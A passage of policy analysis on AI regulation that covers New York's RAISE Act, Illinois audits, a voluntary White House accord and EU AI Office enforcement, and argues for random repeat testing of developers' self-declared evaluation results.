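New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published safety protocols. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

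Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Annual audits are better suited to checking a developer's procedures than its models' capabilities. If time horizons double every four months, the newest model's horizon will be eight times as long a year later, so the previous audit's findings about capability will be of little use. Findings about whether staff respond to alerts, or record their tiers before testing, should stay useful for longer.

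At the federal level, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories include Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody can fine a signatory that chooses a lenient auditor or none.

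### Self-declaration and its defenders

The groups behind the November open letter object to relying on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results, and to follow up its information requests with its full range of powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

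Since August, the Commission has been able to demand employee-level access. Lack of access is therefore no longer a valid defence for regulators not doing more, although it is usually cited along with lack of staff. Before August, the Commission could only hope that companies would volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced none.

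The AI Office's shortage of staff limits how many claims it can verify, but doesn't justify verifying none. Tax authorities, for example, rely on taxpayers to declare their own income and then inspect some of the returns. If the AI Office repeated a random quarter of the evaluations, a developer that misstated its results on all four specified risks would face a 68% chance of a repeat test on at least one of them (1 − 0.75^4). A developer that misstated only one would face a 25% chance. These figures assume that nobody can predict which tests the AI Office will repeat. The chance of detection could be lower, because a repeat test might miss the problem.

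Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that called for active enforcement before August, told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. Random checks are consistent with that advice if the AI Office selects only from those providers.

The law makes such checks harder than they should be. The AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient, which a developer with a complete-looking Model Report would dispute. The Office would probably have to rely on its power to investigate systemic risks instead, consulting the Board each time. It could reduce the dispute by first using Article 91 to request a large random sample of run logs, because errors in those logs would show that the developer's information was insufficient.
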